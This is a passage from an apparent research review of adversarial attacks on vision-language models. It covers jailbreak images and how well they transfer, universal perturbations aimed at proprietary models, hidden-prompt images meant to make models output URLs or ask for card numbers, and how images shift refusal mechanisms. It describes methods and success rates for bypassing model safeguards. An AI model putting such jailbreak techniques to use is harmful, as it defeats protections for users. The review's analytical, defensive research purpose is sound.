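The shifts are changes in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. The ideal observer has w_I = w_T = 1. The ratio w_T/w_I was 1.32 for LLaVA-Interleave-0.5B and 1.23 for LLaVA-1.6, so both gave the text too much weight relative to the image. It was 0.94 for Qwen2-VL and 0.68 for InternVL3. The same false document can therefore mislead one model and leave another unaffected, even if both recognize what is in the photograph equally well.

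Some apparent trust in text is a preference for a particular answer. Suppose one item pairs a photograph of a cat with a document that says "dog", and another pairs a photograph of a dog with a document that says "cat". A model that answers "dog" both times has followed neither source consistently. Each model gave the same answer to both items in 28% to 41% of such pairs.

Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026), in *Which Source Wins?*, provide a check on these differences because they gave every model the same corrupted images and text. They paired a picture of one arithmetic problem with the typed text of another, so a model's answer would show which source it had followed. They then made either the picture or the text progressively harder to read. At the heaviest level, a corrupted picture was blurred, noisy and low in contrast, and corrupted text had about 35% of its characters missing or wrong.

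For six open models, the researchers measured the preference for the text's answer, a_T, over the image's answer, a_I, given the whole input c:

m(c) = (1/|a_T|) log p(a_T | c) − (1/|a_I|) log p(a_I | c)

|a| is the number of tokens in an answer. A positive m means the model favours the text. The researchers corrupted either the text or the image and compared how far m moved towards the clean source in each case.

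On two sets of arithmetic problems, five of the six models reacted more strongly to corrupted text than to corrupted images. The sixth, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reacted about equally to both on one set and more strongly to corrupted images on the other. All six received identical inputs, so this difference can't come from a search that tailored the corruption to each model, as it might in the work of Weissl and colleagues.

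The six models differed on the arithmetic problems, but all of them reacted more strongly to corruption of the image when the researchers replaced those problems with 229 charts, each paired with a written report that contradicted it. So did GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash, judging by their answers alone. The result held when the researchers replaced the chart with a picture of a table, and after they adjusted for how much each corruption reduced accuracy when the model had only the corrupted source.

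Ghosh and colleagues measure which source a model prefers, not whether it fails, and favoring the clean source when the other is hard to read is often sensible. Their measure matched the model's actual answer in only 75.4% of the arithmetic trials where that answer pointed clearly to one source.

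## Whether an image optimised against one model disrupts another

Blur and misspellings can disrupt many models, partly because they aren't designed for a particular one. An optimised perturbation is tailored to the model under attack, so there is less reason to expect it to work on a second model. A large test in 2024 found that such perturbations mostly did not transfer to other models. Several later studies report much more transfer, but many of them tried to cause a wrong answer or description, while the 2024 test tried to make models help with harmful requests.

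### Jailbreak images on more than 40 models

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Some text jailbreaks found on open chat models had also worked on closed ones. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested whether image jailbreaks also transfer from one model to another. They studied more than 40 open VLMs, most of them from the Prismatic family. Prismatic models combine different vision encoders, language models and training data, so the researchers could see whether transfer was more likely between models that shared one of these.

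Researchers optimised an image on one model, attached it to harmful requests, and then tried the same image on other models. Claude 3 Opus scored the answers. To score highly, an answer had to be both harmful and useful to someone with bad intentions.

Researchers optimised images against 30 models, one at a time, and every attack succeeded. Each image worked across many different requests to the model it was optimised against, but it had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same encoder or the same language model. Safety training made no clear difference either.

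Optimising on several models at once often helps an attack transfer, so the researchers also optimised one image for each of three groups of eight VLMs. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group, including on requests not used in the optimisation, but failed on every model outside the group.

Attacking eight models also took about as many steps as attacking one. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an image may have so many possible forms that a search can find one that works against eight particular models without exploiting anything that VLMs have in common. By their estimate, a text trigger of 20 tokens has at most about 10^100 possible forms, while an image of 512 by 512 pixels has about 10^2,000,000.

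### How similar the models had to be

The researchers then made transfer as easy as they could by using models that shared an encoder, a language model and an initial connector, and differed only in one detail of training. The table shows the approximate scores that Claude 3 Opus gave.

| How the target differed from the attacked model | Score with the image |
|---|---|
| No difference | 87.5% |
| Extra training data | 40% to 60%, up from 15% |
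| Two more passes through the same training data | 40%, up from 30% |
| A separate first stage of training for the connector | No transfer |

The two models in the last row start from the same parts, but one model's connector and language model were trained together from the start, while the other's connector was trained alone first. Earlier research had found that the two procedures produce equally good models. It is therefore surprising that two equally capable VLMs that start from the same parts need not be vulnerable to the same image.

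The second-last row shows that an attack can quickly lose its effect as the model is trained further. The researchers optimised an image on a model that had been through its training data once, then tried it on later versions of the same model. It worked best on versions with a quarter or half a pass more training, and after two more passes the effect had nearly gone.

Images worked much better when they were optimised on several near-copies instead of one. The researchers took nine near-copies, optimised an image on eight and tested it on the ninth. The score came close to the maximum for every target except the model with the separate connector stage, where the image still had no effect. An attacker could seldom use this method against a commercial service, because companies rarely publish eight near-copies of the model they sell. The method is more realistic against an open model with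 many public versions.

Schaeffer and colleagues leave open the possibility that transferable jailbreak images exist, and they say that limited computing power kept them from trying more sophisticated attacks. *UltraBreak* (2026) reports much better transfer of jailbreak images between models.

### Attacks that only need a wrong answer

In *LAMP*, Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues (2026) set the easier goal of making models answer questions incorrectly. They worked with VLMs that take several images at once, and assumed an attacker could alter only some of the images. They optimised two fixed patterns on a surrogate model, Mantis-CLIP, limiting the change in any colour value to 12 on the 0 to 255 scale. Broadly, the optimisation made correct answers less likely and drew the model's attention towards the altered images, so that the attack would also affect how it processed the unaltered ones.

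The researchers added the same two patterns to questions from five tests and gave the altered questions to the surrogate and six other open models. They also tried several earlier attacks, including their own version of Schaeffer and colleagues' method. The table averages the success rates over the five tests.

| Model | *LAMP* | Method from the 2024 jailbreak study |
|---|---|---|
| Mantis-CLIP (surrogate) | 71.9% | 48.9% |
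| Mantis-SIGLIP | 71.9% | 47.4% |
| Mantis-Idefics2 | 72.4% | 38.8% |
| VILA-1.5 | 76.2% | 36.3% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 78.9% | 36.3% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 79.9% | 33.7% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 79.4% | 31.7% |

On these figures, the attack was no less effective on the unseen models than on the surrogate, and it was more effective on most of them. But any incorrect answer counts as a success, even if the model would have got the question wrong without the attack.

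The last column shows roughly how much this matters. Under the older attack, Qwen-2.5 was wrong on at most 31.7% of the questions. Unless that attack improved its answers, its ordinary error rate can't have been much higher, so the *LAMP* patterns must have raised it by roughly 48 points or more. By the same reasoning, they raised the surrogate's error rate by at least 23 points. The effect on unseen models therefore seems real and large, even if the success rates overstate it.

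However, some of the comparison figures may contain copying errors. The older method's scores on VILA-1.5 and LLaVA-v1.6 match to two decimal places in all five tests. On Mantis-CLIP, its five scores are identical to those of a different attack. The estimates above are therefore less secure, and another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the finding that unseen models are easier to fool than the surrogate.

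High error rates can also result from different kinds of failure. On BLINK, a multiple-choice test of visual perception, the seven models answered 84% to 88% of the questions wrong under attack. Random guessing among four options would produce only 75% errors. The models must either have chosen wrong options more often than chance or have given answers that matched none of the options. The second kind of failure would be closer to Kimi-VL's malformed output than to a mistake about the picture.

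If the transfer is as strong as the results suggest, the huge number of possible images cannot be the whole reason jailbreak images failed to transfer. Each *LAMP* pattern covers 336 by 336 pixels and, even within the size limit, can take more than 10^470,000 forms.

*MADA-Attack* (2026) also optimises a universal perturbation, but uses both text and images to disrupt the link a model makes between the two. Its average success rate was 82.60% on image classification and 73.42% on captioning. The paper reports strong transfer, and an advantage of 10% over the best earlier method on visual question answering. Averages like these are weaker evidence of transfer than separate results for each pair of surrogate and target, because a high score on the surrogate can offset low scores on other models.

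### A texture pattern and an altered prompt

*Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models*, by Fang, Fang and Wang (2026), appears to offer even better evidence that attacks transfer. Its image pattern has to follow textures of particular sizes, which is meant to keep it inconspicuous and help it work on different photographs. The attack also alters the prompt. It aims to make every answer resemble "I am sorry", so it seeks a chosen output rather than just disrupting the answer.

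The researchers scored each answer higher the closer its meaning was to the chosen phrase. They optimised the attack on one open model at a time, using only the model's responses, and then tried it on three others. On unaltered inputs the average scores were between 0.36 and 0.46.

| Model used to optimise the attack | Score on that model | Scores on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.883 | 0.820 to 0.865 |
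| MiniGPT-4 | 0.894 | 0.864 to 0.868 |
| Flamingo | 0.895 | 0.821 to 0.866 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.849 | 0.819 to 0.822 |

These figures are too regular to be strong evidence. For the attack optimised on LLaVA, the scores on MiniGPT-4 are exactly 0.030 below those on LLaVA in all four tasks. For the attack optimised on MiniGPT-4, the scores on LLaVA and BLIP-2 match each other in every task. Separate measurements would very rarely produce such patterns.

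The models may also have apologised less often than the scores imply. Two sample outputs from LLaVA under attack, "A tiger eating meat" and "Two hedgehogs fighting", describe the pictures incorrectly but do not resemble "I am sorry".

The transfer scores are for changes to the image and the prompt together, so it is hard to tell what transferred. In one test on LLaVA, removing the prompt change lowered the score from 0.872 to 0.693, compared with 0.42 for unaltered inputs. The image pattern therefore had a substantial effect on its own in that test.

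### Disturbing an answer without choosing it

In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) checked the same answers for both disruption and a chosen output. They chose seven phrases that an attacker might want a model to produce, such as "visit www.example.com" and "tell me your card number". For each phrase, they optimised images on groups of two, three or four open VLMs. A separate network turned each image into a faint pattern, which they added to seven ordinary pictures (three photographs and four screenshots or documents). No colour value changed by more than 16.

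They asked 15 harmless questions about each picture, with and without the pattern, which gave 6,615 pairs of answers. In 66.4% of the pairs, the wording differed by more than a set threshold. Only 50 pairs (0.756%) contained anything related to the attacker's phrase, and two of those contained the phrase itself or a very close variant.

| Model | Wording changed | Answer changed substantially, according to an AI judge | Any of the attacker's content |
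|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 100.0% | 79.2% | 0.91% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 100.0% | 56.2% | 0.95% |
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | 98.6% | 63.0% | 1.57% |
| BLIP-2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.00% |

The overall figure of 66.4% does not describe any of these models, because three of them changed their wording almost every time and BLIP-2, which supplied a third of the pairs, never did. The disturbance rate rose from 50.0% with two surrogates to 66.2% with three and 74.7% with four. But BLIP-2 was in every group, so its share of the answers fell from a half to a third and then a quarter. That change alone would produce almost exactly this rise, so the rise is no evidence that larger groups made the attack stronger.

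A change in wording is also weak evidence of disruption. By the judge's stricter standard, the pattern disturbed 46.6% of all answers. Liu and Lao compared answers about altered pictures with answers about clean ones, but not with answers about pictures carrying random noise of the same strength. Such noise might have disturbed some of the same answers, so the optimisation may account for only part of the effect.

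The few traces of the attacker's phrases are similarly hard to interpret. Both near-exact cases involved the web address. In the one the paper describes, Qwen2.5-VL-3B included the address when it transcribed a screenshot of code for a web browser. Many of the other traces were vaguer, such as the word "PRESIDENT" in an answer when the chosen phrase was about a rigged election. The researchers say that successes cluster on screenshots and documents. This is true of the clearest cases, but across all 50 cases the rate was 0.77% on screenshots and documents and 0.74% on photographs.

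BLIP-2 was one of the surrogate models used to optimise every attack, and it received the same altered pictures and questions as the other models in its group, yet none of its 2,205 answers changed measurably. Liu and Lao offer three possible reasons. The network that spread the pattern onto ordinary pictures may have lost the part that affected BLIP-2, shrinking the picture for BLIP-2 and compressing it into 32 tokens may have removed the pattern, or the optimisation may have favoured the other models from the start. They did not test BLIP-2 on the original optimised image, which would help to separate these explanations.

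A result of exactly zero could also mean that BLIP-2's answers did not depend on the picture at all in this set-up. Swapping in a completely different photograph would test this. BLIP-2 does not look immune in the results of Fang, Fang and Wang, although their attack also altered the prompt.

*VisInject* scored each attack only on models it had been optimised against, so the percentages do not measure transfer. The researchers tested one image, the code screenshot that had worked so well on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on an unseen model, GPT-4o. GPT-4o detected the distortion, transcribed the code correctly and did not output the web address.

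### Does disruption transfer more easily than a chosen output?

Far more answers count as success when the attacker only wants to disturb a model, so it seems natural that disruption would transfer more easily. If S is the set of answers that count as success, then

success rate = share of inputs x for which f(x + δ) is in S

Making S larger can never lower the rate for a given set of answers. In *VisInject*, an answer that gains a web address will usually count as disturbed too, but most disturbed answers contain no web address. Some of the gap between 66.4% and 0.756% therefore comes from the definitions and would exist even if attacks were just as effective on another model.

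Whether disruption transfers better depends on how much of the effect survives the move:

share retained = (rise in success rate on the unseen model) / (rise in success rate on the surrogate)

Suppose an attack raises the rate of wrong answers by 60 percentage points on the surrogate and 30 on another model. It also makes a chosen phrase appear in 2% of the surrogate's answers and 1% of the other model's, up from zero on both. On both models, the attack causes wrong answers far more often than it produces the phrase, but both effects are half as large on the second model, so disruption has transferred no better than the phrase.

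The jailbreak images kept almost none of their effect between ordinary pairs of models. Between near-copies with different training data, they kept roughly a third to three-fifths, assuming that the attacked model also started at about 15%. The *LAMP* patterns seem to have kept all of their effect. This comparison supports the argument, but the two studies also differ in their methods, models and measures of success.

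One result in *LAMP* suggests that transfer depends on more than the attack's goal. Ishmam and colleagues applied the method from the 2024 jailbreak study to questions where any wrong answer counted as a success. The success rate was 48.9% on the surrogate but only about 32% to 39% on five of the six unseen models, and those lower rates may be little more than the models' ordinary errors. If the figures are right, an easier goal was not enough to make the older method transfer, and the way the attack was optimised made much of the difference.

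Some attacks with a chosen goal also transfer very well. In one line of work, the goal is to make the model describe a different picture that the attacker has chosen. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates for this kind of attack of 100% on GPT-5 and 97% on Gemini-2.5-Pro, using images optimised on other models.

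These results are compatible with the idea that a larger S helps attacks transfer. A model can describe a chosen picture of a cat in thousands of ways, many of which would count, whereas only a few strings contain a particular web address. But the number of acceptable answers cannot fully explain the results, since a harmful answer can also take many forms and the jailbreak images still failed. Making a model identify a cat that isn't there may transfer more easily because the model is still describing an image as it normally would, whereas a jailbreak image has to stop the model from refusing.

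Disruption is also easier to achieve because almost any visible damage to an image, such as blur or noise, will change some answers in many models. A pattern that harms an unseen model might therefore be acting as ordinary noise there, even if it exploits a specific weakness of the surrogate. Only a comparison with random noise on the unseen model can rule this out.

### Different encoders and proprietary models

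Many attacks optimise a pattern on a vision encoder alone, because this takes much less compute than attacking a whole VLM. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that most studies of these attacks assume the target has the same encoder as the surrogate or a very similar one. Success on such a target is weak evidence that the attack would work on an unrelated model.

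When two models have different encoders, an image optimised against one disrupts the other only if it changes the output of the other's encoder and that change carries through the connector and language model to the answer. Zhang, Bai and colleagues found that existing attacks often transfer poorly in this situation.

They also measured the Jaccard overlap between the 20% of image patches that matter most to each model. The overlap was 0.156 between SigLIP and the larger of two versions of CLIP, a widely used encoder trained to match images with text. It was 0.095 between SigLIP and the smaller CLIP, and 0.112 between the VLM LLaVA and the larger CLIP. Two random sets of this size would have an overlap of about 0.11. An attack that concentrates on the regions most important to its surrogate may therefore hardly do better than chance at finding the regions that matter to its target.

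Their own method uses a written description of the image to choose where to concentrate the changes. The regions it selected had an overlap of 0.223 with those LLaVA relied on, about twice the chance level. They report that the method transferred to a range of open and commercial VLMs better than earlier encoder-based attacks did.

*LAMP* tests a change of encoder more directly. Its patterns caused errors on 71.9% of questions for each of Mantis-CLIP and Mantis-SIGLIP, which use the different encoders in their names. However, the two models belong to the same family, and the patterns were optimised on that family's training data. The attack also worked on models from other families, including two from Qwen, which is better evidence that it can transfer to models with little connection to the surrogate. All the targets were open models.

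Results on proprietary models are harder to interpret because their makers rarely say which encoder they use. An attack that works on GPT-5 succeeds without access to the model's internals, but that may be because GPT-5's encoder is similar to one of the surrogates.

The transfer to proprietary models is real but very uneven. Zhao and colleagues compared their attack with an earlier version:

| Target | Earlier version | New version |
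|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 100% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 83% | 97% |
| Claude-4.0 | 8% | 30% |

Results from the earlier version of the attack alone would have made Claude-4.0 look almost immune. The new version succeeded against it nearly four times as often, so a low transfer rate can reflect the limits of the attack as well as the strength of the model. Even so, the new version still failed in about 70% of attempts on Claude-4.0, while it almost never failed on the other two models.

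These attacks generally optimise a new perturbation for each image, so they don't show that one fixed pattern works everywhere. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to get much closer to a single trigger in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*. They use several open encoders as surrogates to optimise one pattern for each chosen target, such as a cat. Adding that pattern to any photograph should then make an unknown model identify a cat in it.

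On photographs not used in the optimisation, the new patterns had a success rate 23.7 percentage points higher than the best earlier universal method on GPT-4o, and 19.9 points higher on Gemini-2.0. Their success rates were therefore at least 23.7% and 19.9%. This shows that a fixed pattern can sometimes convey a chosen idea to models it wasn't optimised against, even on new photographs. The advantage doesn't show that the pattern works on most photographs, which the usual definition of a universal perturbation requires.

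Fang, Fang and Wang report that attacks optimised on LLaVA had success rates of 41.3% on Gemini-2.0, 37.9% on GPT-4o and 49.6% on Claude-3.5. Their other results contain irregularities, and it is also unclear how the altered prompt reached these services. The method changes the numbers that represent the prompt inside a model, and users of a commercial service can't edit those numbers.

All of the proprietary models in these tests are at least a generation old, so the attacks' failures on Claude-4.0 and successes on GPT-5 do not show whether the successors to those models are vulnerable. The tests on successive versions of one open model showed that even modest further training can make an optimised image lose most of its effect.

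## Why models share some failures and not others

Two VLMs may have the same encoder, related language models or similar training data, and any of these could make them fail on the same inputs. Most studies compare finished models, which usually differ in all three. The few experiments that change one factor and keep the rest fixed are therefore much stronger evidence than correlations between finished models.

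### A shared vision encoder

In a VLM with a separate encoder, the language model gets information about a picture only through that encoder. If the encoder gives two different pictures almost the same vectors, every model that uses it will have trouble distinguishing them.

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes a search for such pictures with CLIP, which most open VLMs used at the time. The researchers kept pairs whose CLIP vectors were nearly identical (a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means the same direction) but whose vectors from DINOv2, an encoder trained without any text, were different (below 0.6). They wrote 300 simple questions about 150 pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of them correctly. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered both questions correctly, so random guessing would score 25%. Every model except GPT-4V and Gemini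 scored lower.

The researchers then sorted the questions into nine visual patterns, such as counting and orientation. LLaVA 1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP, tended to do badly on the same patterns as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. With only nine patterns, however, a measured correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.93. Some patterns may also be hard for any model. *SafetyPairs* (2025) likewise reports that a version of LLaVA 1.5 that screens images for unsafe content made more mistakes on pairs of images with more similar CLIP encodings.

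In a controlled test in the 2024 study, the researchers trained several versions of LLaVA with the same recipe but replaced varying amounts of CLIP's output with DINOv2's. Increasing DINOv2's share improved results on the difficult pairs until that share reached about three-quarters, but it also made the model worse at following instructions. The encoder therefore caused some of the failures. The test favours DINOv2, though, because the researchers had picked pictures that DINOv2 could tell apart and CLIP could not.

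In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) showed that an attacker can change how a VLM describes an image by targeting only its encoder. They computed a perturbation that moved the encoder's output as far as possible from its original value, ignoring the connector and the language model. Then they asked the whole VLM to describe the picture. With a limit of about 13 on the 0 to 255 scale, the attack changed the meaning of the description at least 93% of the time in each of four models. The encoders held only 1.6% to 18% of the models' parameters. The researchers did not test whether random noise of the same strength would also change some descriptions.

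Making the encoder's output resemble that of a chosen picture was much harder. At the same limit, this worked 41% of the time on Granite-Vision and 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision. Raising the limit fourfold did not help against Phi-3.5-Vision. A looser limit can never make the best possible attack worse, so the search may have worked badly on this model. The 2% is therefore only weak evidence that its encoder is robust.

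Zini and colleagues attacked each model through its own encoder and left transfer between models to future work. If two VLMs have exactly the same encoder, an image that corrupts the encoder's output corrupts the input to both language models. But developers often keep training the encoder along with the rest of the model, so two VLMs can start from the same encoder and end up with different ones.

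*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest to a controlled test of whether transfer depends on the encoder. The researchers put different encoders into LLaVA, kept the language model the same, and optimised images to cause any wrong output. The images transferred well among encoders based on CLIP and between two encoders from another family, AdvXL, but poorly from one family to the other. Most of the encoders were trained to resist attacks, so ordinary ones may behave differently.

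Schaeffer and colleagues' jailbreak images failed to transfer even between models with the same encoder, perhaps because a jailbreak also depends on how the connector and the language model process the encoder's output. A shared encoder therefore better explains why two models misread the same picture than why they comply with the same harmful request.

### A shared language model

Some failures remain even when the encoder has captured everything the model needs. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) tested VLMs on very simple drawings, with tasks that included a question about two circles and counting the points where lines on a chart cross. In two small models, LLaVA-OneVision and Phi-3.5, simple classifiers trained on the visual features, both before and after the connector, solved these two tasks with at least 99.47% accuracy. The information had reached the language model, which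 failed to turn it into the right answer.

*VLMs Need Words* (2026) finds that VLMs use visual detail much better when they can name it, apparently because a name lets them replace a visual comparison with a verbal one. Shapes without names could therefore be a common weak spot for models with quite different encoders. Training on the task itself reduced this dependence on names, so the weakness seems to be learned rather than a fixed limit of the design.

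Building on the same family of language models does not seem to be enough to make two vision-language models fail alike. Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 both build on Qwen3 language models, and in Weissl and colleagues' tests, altered prompts worked against both on photographs of a single object. On photographs with several kinds of object, however, altered prompts made Qwen3-VL-4B misplace or omit boxes in 17.5% of cases and InternVL3.5-8B in 71.2%.

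This comparison is rather loose because the two finished models differ in size, encoder and training, and the tool tested each on its own set of photographs. The result shows that related language models are not enough to make two VLMs equally sensitive to a bad prompt, but not how much the language model contributes.

The language model clearly matters for refusals. Li and colleagues looked for "safety neurons", single units in the network whose removal makes a model refuse fewer harmful requests. They found between 48 and 130 for harmful text in each of their models, but only 0 to 9 for harmful images. In most models with visual safety neurons, removing them reduced refusals of images like those used in the search, with a median drop of 17 points. But these neurons seemed to respond to superficial features of that set of images. The models therefore have a similar kind of mechanism for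 refusing harmful text, but the search found no comparable mechanism for harmful images.

### Joint training and common data

A language model may also change while it learns to work with images. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute about this. The paper that introduced VLGuard, a dataset for safety training, suggested that the language model forgets some of its earlier safety training and that the new training data contains harmful examples. Other teams found that the language model's own safety hardly changed.

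If joint training makes a VLM forget how to refuse, the model should answer more harmful requests even when no image is attached. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) found very little of this on a set of 1,110 harmful requests. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 1.9% of them as plain text and to 56.9% with a blank image. On a second set, of jailbreak prompts, the unsafe rate rose from 12.7% to 23.9% with the image. At least on the first set, most of the model's ability to refuse had survived joint training, but the image stopped it from working.

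The details of joint training still affect which images work on which models. Schaeffer and colleagues compared nearly identical models that started from the same parts, and found that training the connector separately first was enough to stop a jailbreak image from transferring. The comparison was controlled, but it covered only one design and one kind of attack.

A much older explanation is that models fail on the same inputs because they were trained on similar data. Tramèr and colleagues found in 2017 that the perturbations that fool one classifier span a space of many dimensions, and that perturbations from a good part of this space also fool a second classifier. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that classifiers learn faint patterns in their data that predict the label but mean nothing to people. Two classifiers trained on similar data would learn many of the same patterns, and a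 perturbation that exploits them would fool both. Wallace and colleagues' trigger word "nobody" is a similar case in text.

Recent results fit this idea without proving it. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) reports attacks on models that match images with captions. Images optimised against one version of CLIP made another version retrieve the wrong match about 84% of the time, but succeeded only 32% or 50% of the time against ALBEF, depending on the direction of the search. One version of CLIP is a transformer and the other is a convolutional network, so shared architecture is unlikely to explain why the attack worked on both. But the two versions share both training data and training method, and ALBEF differs in both, so the comparison can't separate the effects of data and method. Nobody seems to have trained matched VLMs on overlapping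 and separate data to see whether shared data leads to more shared failures.

### Safety and reasoning training

After a model's initial training, developers usually train it further to make it safer or to teach it to reason before it answers. Zhang and colleagues' blank-image experiment includes several pairs of closely related models, and in some pairs the white image made one model refuse more and the other refuse less. Positive shifts again mean that the model refused more.

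| Models compared | Main difference | Shift in the first | Shift in the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Clean and Mixed | Safety data used in training | −0.85 | +0.48 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Instruct and Thinking | Later training, including reasoning | +0.52 | −0.54 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B, Instruct and Thinking | Later training, including reasoning | +0.64 | +0.76 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, reasoning off and on | Reasoning mode only | −0.26 | +0.15 |
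| GLM-4.6V-Flash, reasoning off and on | Reasoning mode only | −0.05 | −0.64 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, reasoning off and on | Reasoning mode only | −0.85 | −0.95 |

When the harmless requests were given as plain text, the two Qwen3-VL models refused almost equally often, Instruct 50.3% of the time and Thinking 50.8%. With the canvas, Instruct refused 77.6% and Thinking refused 27.8%. Their text-only rates are too close to explain this gap, but it could come from the Thinking model's different training or from the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

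Safety data is the most likely cause of the difference between the two versions of LLaVA, since they have the same design and neither has a reasoning mode. The Mixed version had VLGuard safety training, and Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a white image increases refusals after such training. Perhaps a model trained on many examples of refusals with images attached learns to associate any image with refusing. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model on the same refusals with and without images.

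InternVL3.5-8B offers the best-controlled comparison because its weights are the same with reasoning on or off. It is also the hardest case to interpret, because added text affects it too. With reasoning on, filler text raised refusals more than an image of the same length at every size tested. With reasoning off, filler had about the same effect as the largest image, but a much weaker effect than the two smaller ones. Reasoning evidently changes how this model reacts to longer input, so images may explain only part of the reversal.

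Reasoning doesn't consistently make models stricter or looser. It was associated with a looser response to the canvas in GLM-4.6V-Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B, a stricter one in InternVL3.5-8B, and little change in Kimi-VL and MiMo-VL. Models with a similar recipe do seem to change in the same direction, since all four Instruct versions of Qwen3-VL became stricter, though the largest only slightly. The comparisons show that two models can share an encoder and a language model and still fail in opposite ways. Zhang and colleagues say they can't explain why a given model becomes stricter or looser.

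### How a blank image reaches the decision to refuse

Zhang and colleagues also examined the internals of five of their models. In 19 of the 22 settings, the canvas image came after the request, so it could affect only later positions. It still clearly shifted the refusal threshold in 14 of those 19.

To find out how the canvas affects the models, the researchers blocked attention to the image. The visual tokens stayed in the input, so its length did not change, but no later position could attend to them. If the canvas acts through attention to these tokens, the block should undo its effect. The table gives refusal rates on harmless requests, using 100 requests for Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL and 659 for the others.

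| Model | Text only | With canvas | With canvas, attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 46% | 82% | 55% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct | 10% | 26% | 17% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Mixed | 54.3% | 67.8% | 62.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean | 20.0% | 4.6% | 9.1% |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, reasoning off | 42.6% | 19.9% | 52.7% |

In all five models, the block moved the refusal rate back towards the text-only rate, whether the canvas had raised or lowered it. The change in Kimi-VL could be due to chance. In MiMo-VL, the refusal rate ended up above the text-only rate, perhaps because the unread tokens still shift the positions of later words, or because the block itself disturbs the model.

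The block was fairly selective in Qwen3-VL. Of the 37 requests that the model refused only with the canvas, it answered 27 again under the block, compared with 3 of the 45 that it had refused with or without the canvas. Blocking only the last nine of its 36 layers made no clear difference, so the model had already taken in the relevant image information in earlier layers. The evidence is less specific for the two LLaVA models because their image comes before the request, so the block also changes how they process the request.

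A second test used the hidden state, the vector a model computes at each position and layer. In text models, researchers had found a direction in the hidden state, at the last position of the input, that separates requests the model will refuse from those it will answer. Zhang and colleagues measured how far each request lay along this direction and called the result the refusal signal. They used text-only requests to work out how the signal relates to refusals, then predicted how much the canvas should change refusals of harmless requests.

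| Model | Actual change | Change predicted from the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | +27.6 points | +15.4 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct | +19.0 | −2.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Mixed | +15.2 | −0.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean | −16.6 | −13.3 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, reasoning off | −23.7 | −50.8 |

In three models, the canvas had already moved the signal in the right direction before the model generated any text. In Kimi-VL and the Mixed version of LLaVA, refusals rose but the signal barely changed. In those two models, the canvas may take effect later, or along a direction that the signal doesn't measure. Either way, two versions of LLaVA with the same design differ both in how the canvas affects them and in where that effect appears.

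These measurements are correlations, so the researchers also intervened on Qwen3-VL-8B. They averaged the change that the canvas makes to the hidden state and added it to 100 harmless requests with no image. Refusals rose from 44 to 65. Subtracting the same change from requests with the canvas lowered refusals from 81 to 64. Random changes of the same size had no clear effect. This is good causal evidence that the change in hidden state produces about half of the canvas's effect, but only for harmless requests to this one model.

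### A common internal shift and opposite effects

Two earlier studies proposed a much simpler account, in which images make VLMs more likely to treat requests as safe. Liu and colleagues found that inputs with an image, even a blank one, formed a separate cluster in the hidden states of LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and ShareGPT4V. They argued that the language model had learned to refuse from text alone, and that adding an image moves its hidden states outside the region where that training works. All three models use the same language model, Vicuna, so they are not three independent cases.

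Zou and colleagues measured the direction of the shift in LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. With averages taken over many requests,

m = (average hidden state with an image) − (average hidden state as text)

s = (average hidden state for safe text) − (average hidden state for unsafe text)

Let m be the shift that an image causes in the model, and s the direction from unsafe to safe. A positive cosine between them means the image has moved the model towards the safe side. The cosine was above 0.7 for harmful requests that got past the model's safeguards and below 0.2 for those that did not. Blank images also gave a positive value. Zou and colleagues trained a classifier to separate safe from unsafe text, and it labelled about 70% of the unsafe requests with images as safe.

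Both studies measured behaviour on harmful requests only. Liu and colleagues' models already refused nearly all of the first set as text, so an image could hardly have made them refuse more. Zou and colleagues' results also vary more than their explanation suggests. In three of their five models, harmful requests succeeded less often with pictures from an image generator than as text alone. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, for instance, the success rate was 45.4% with pictures and 49.2% without.

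*A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Bodin and colleagues, 2026) covered more kinds of model, with tests on five models at three layers each. In every model, an image moved the hidden state in a consistent direction for all the harmful prompts tested, and harmless and jailbreak images moved it in similar directions. Subtracting this shift at one layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B raised refusals from 15.9% to 61.9%, while subtracting a random vector of the same size left them at 15.9%.

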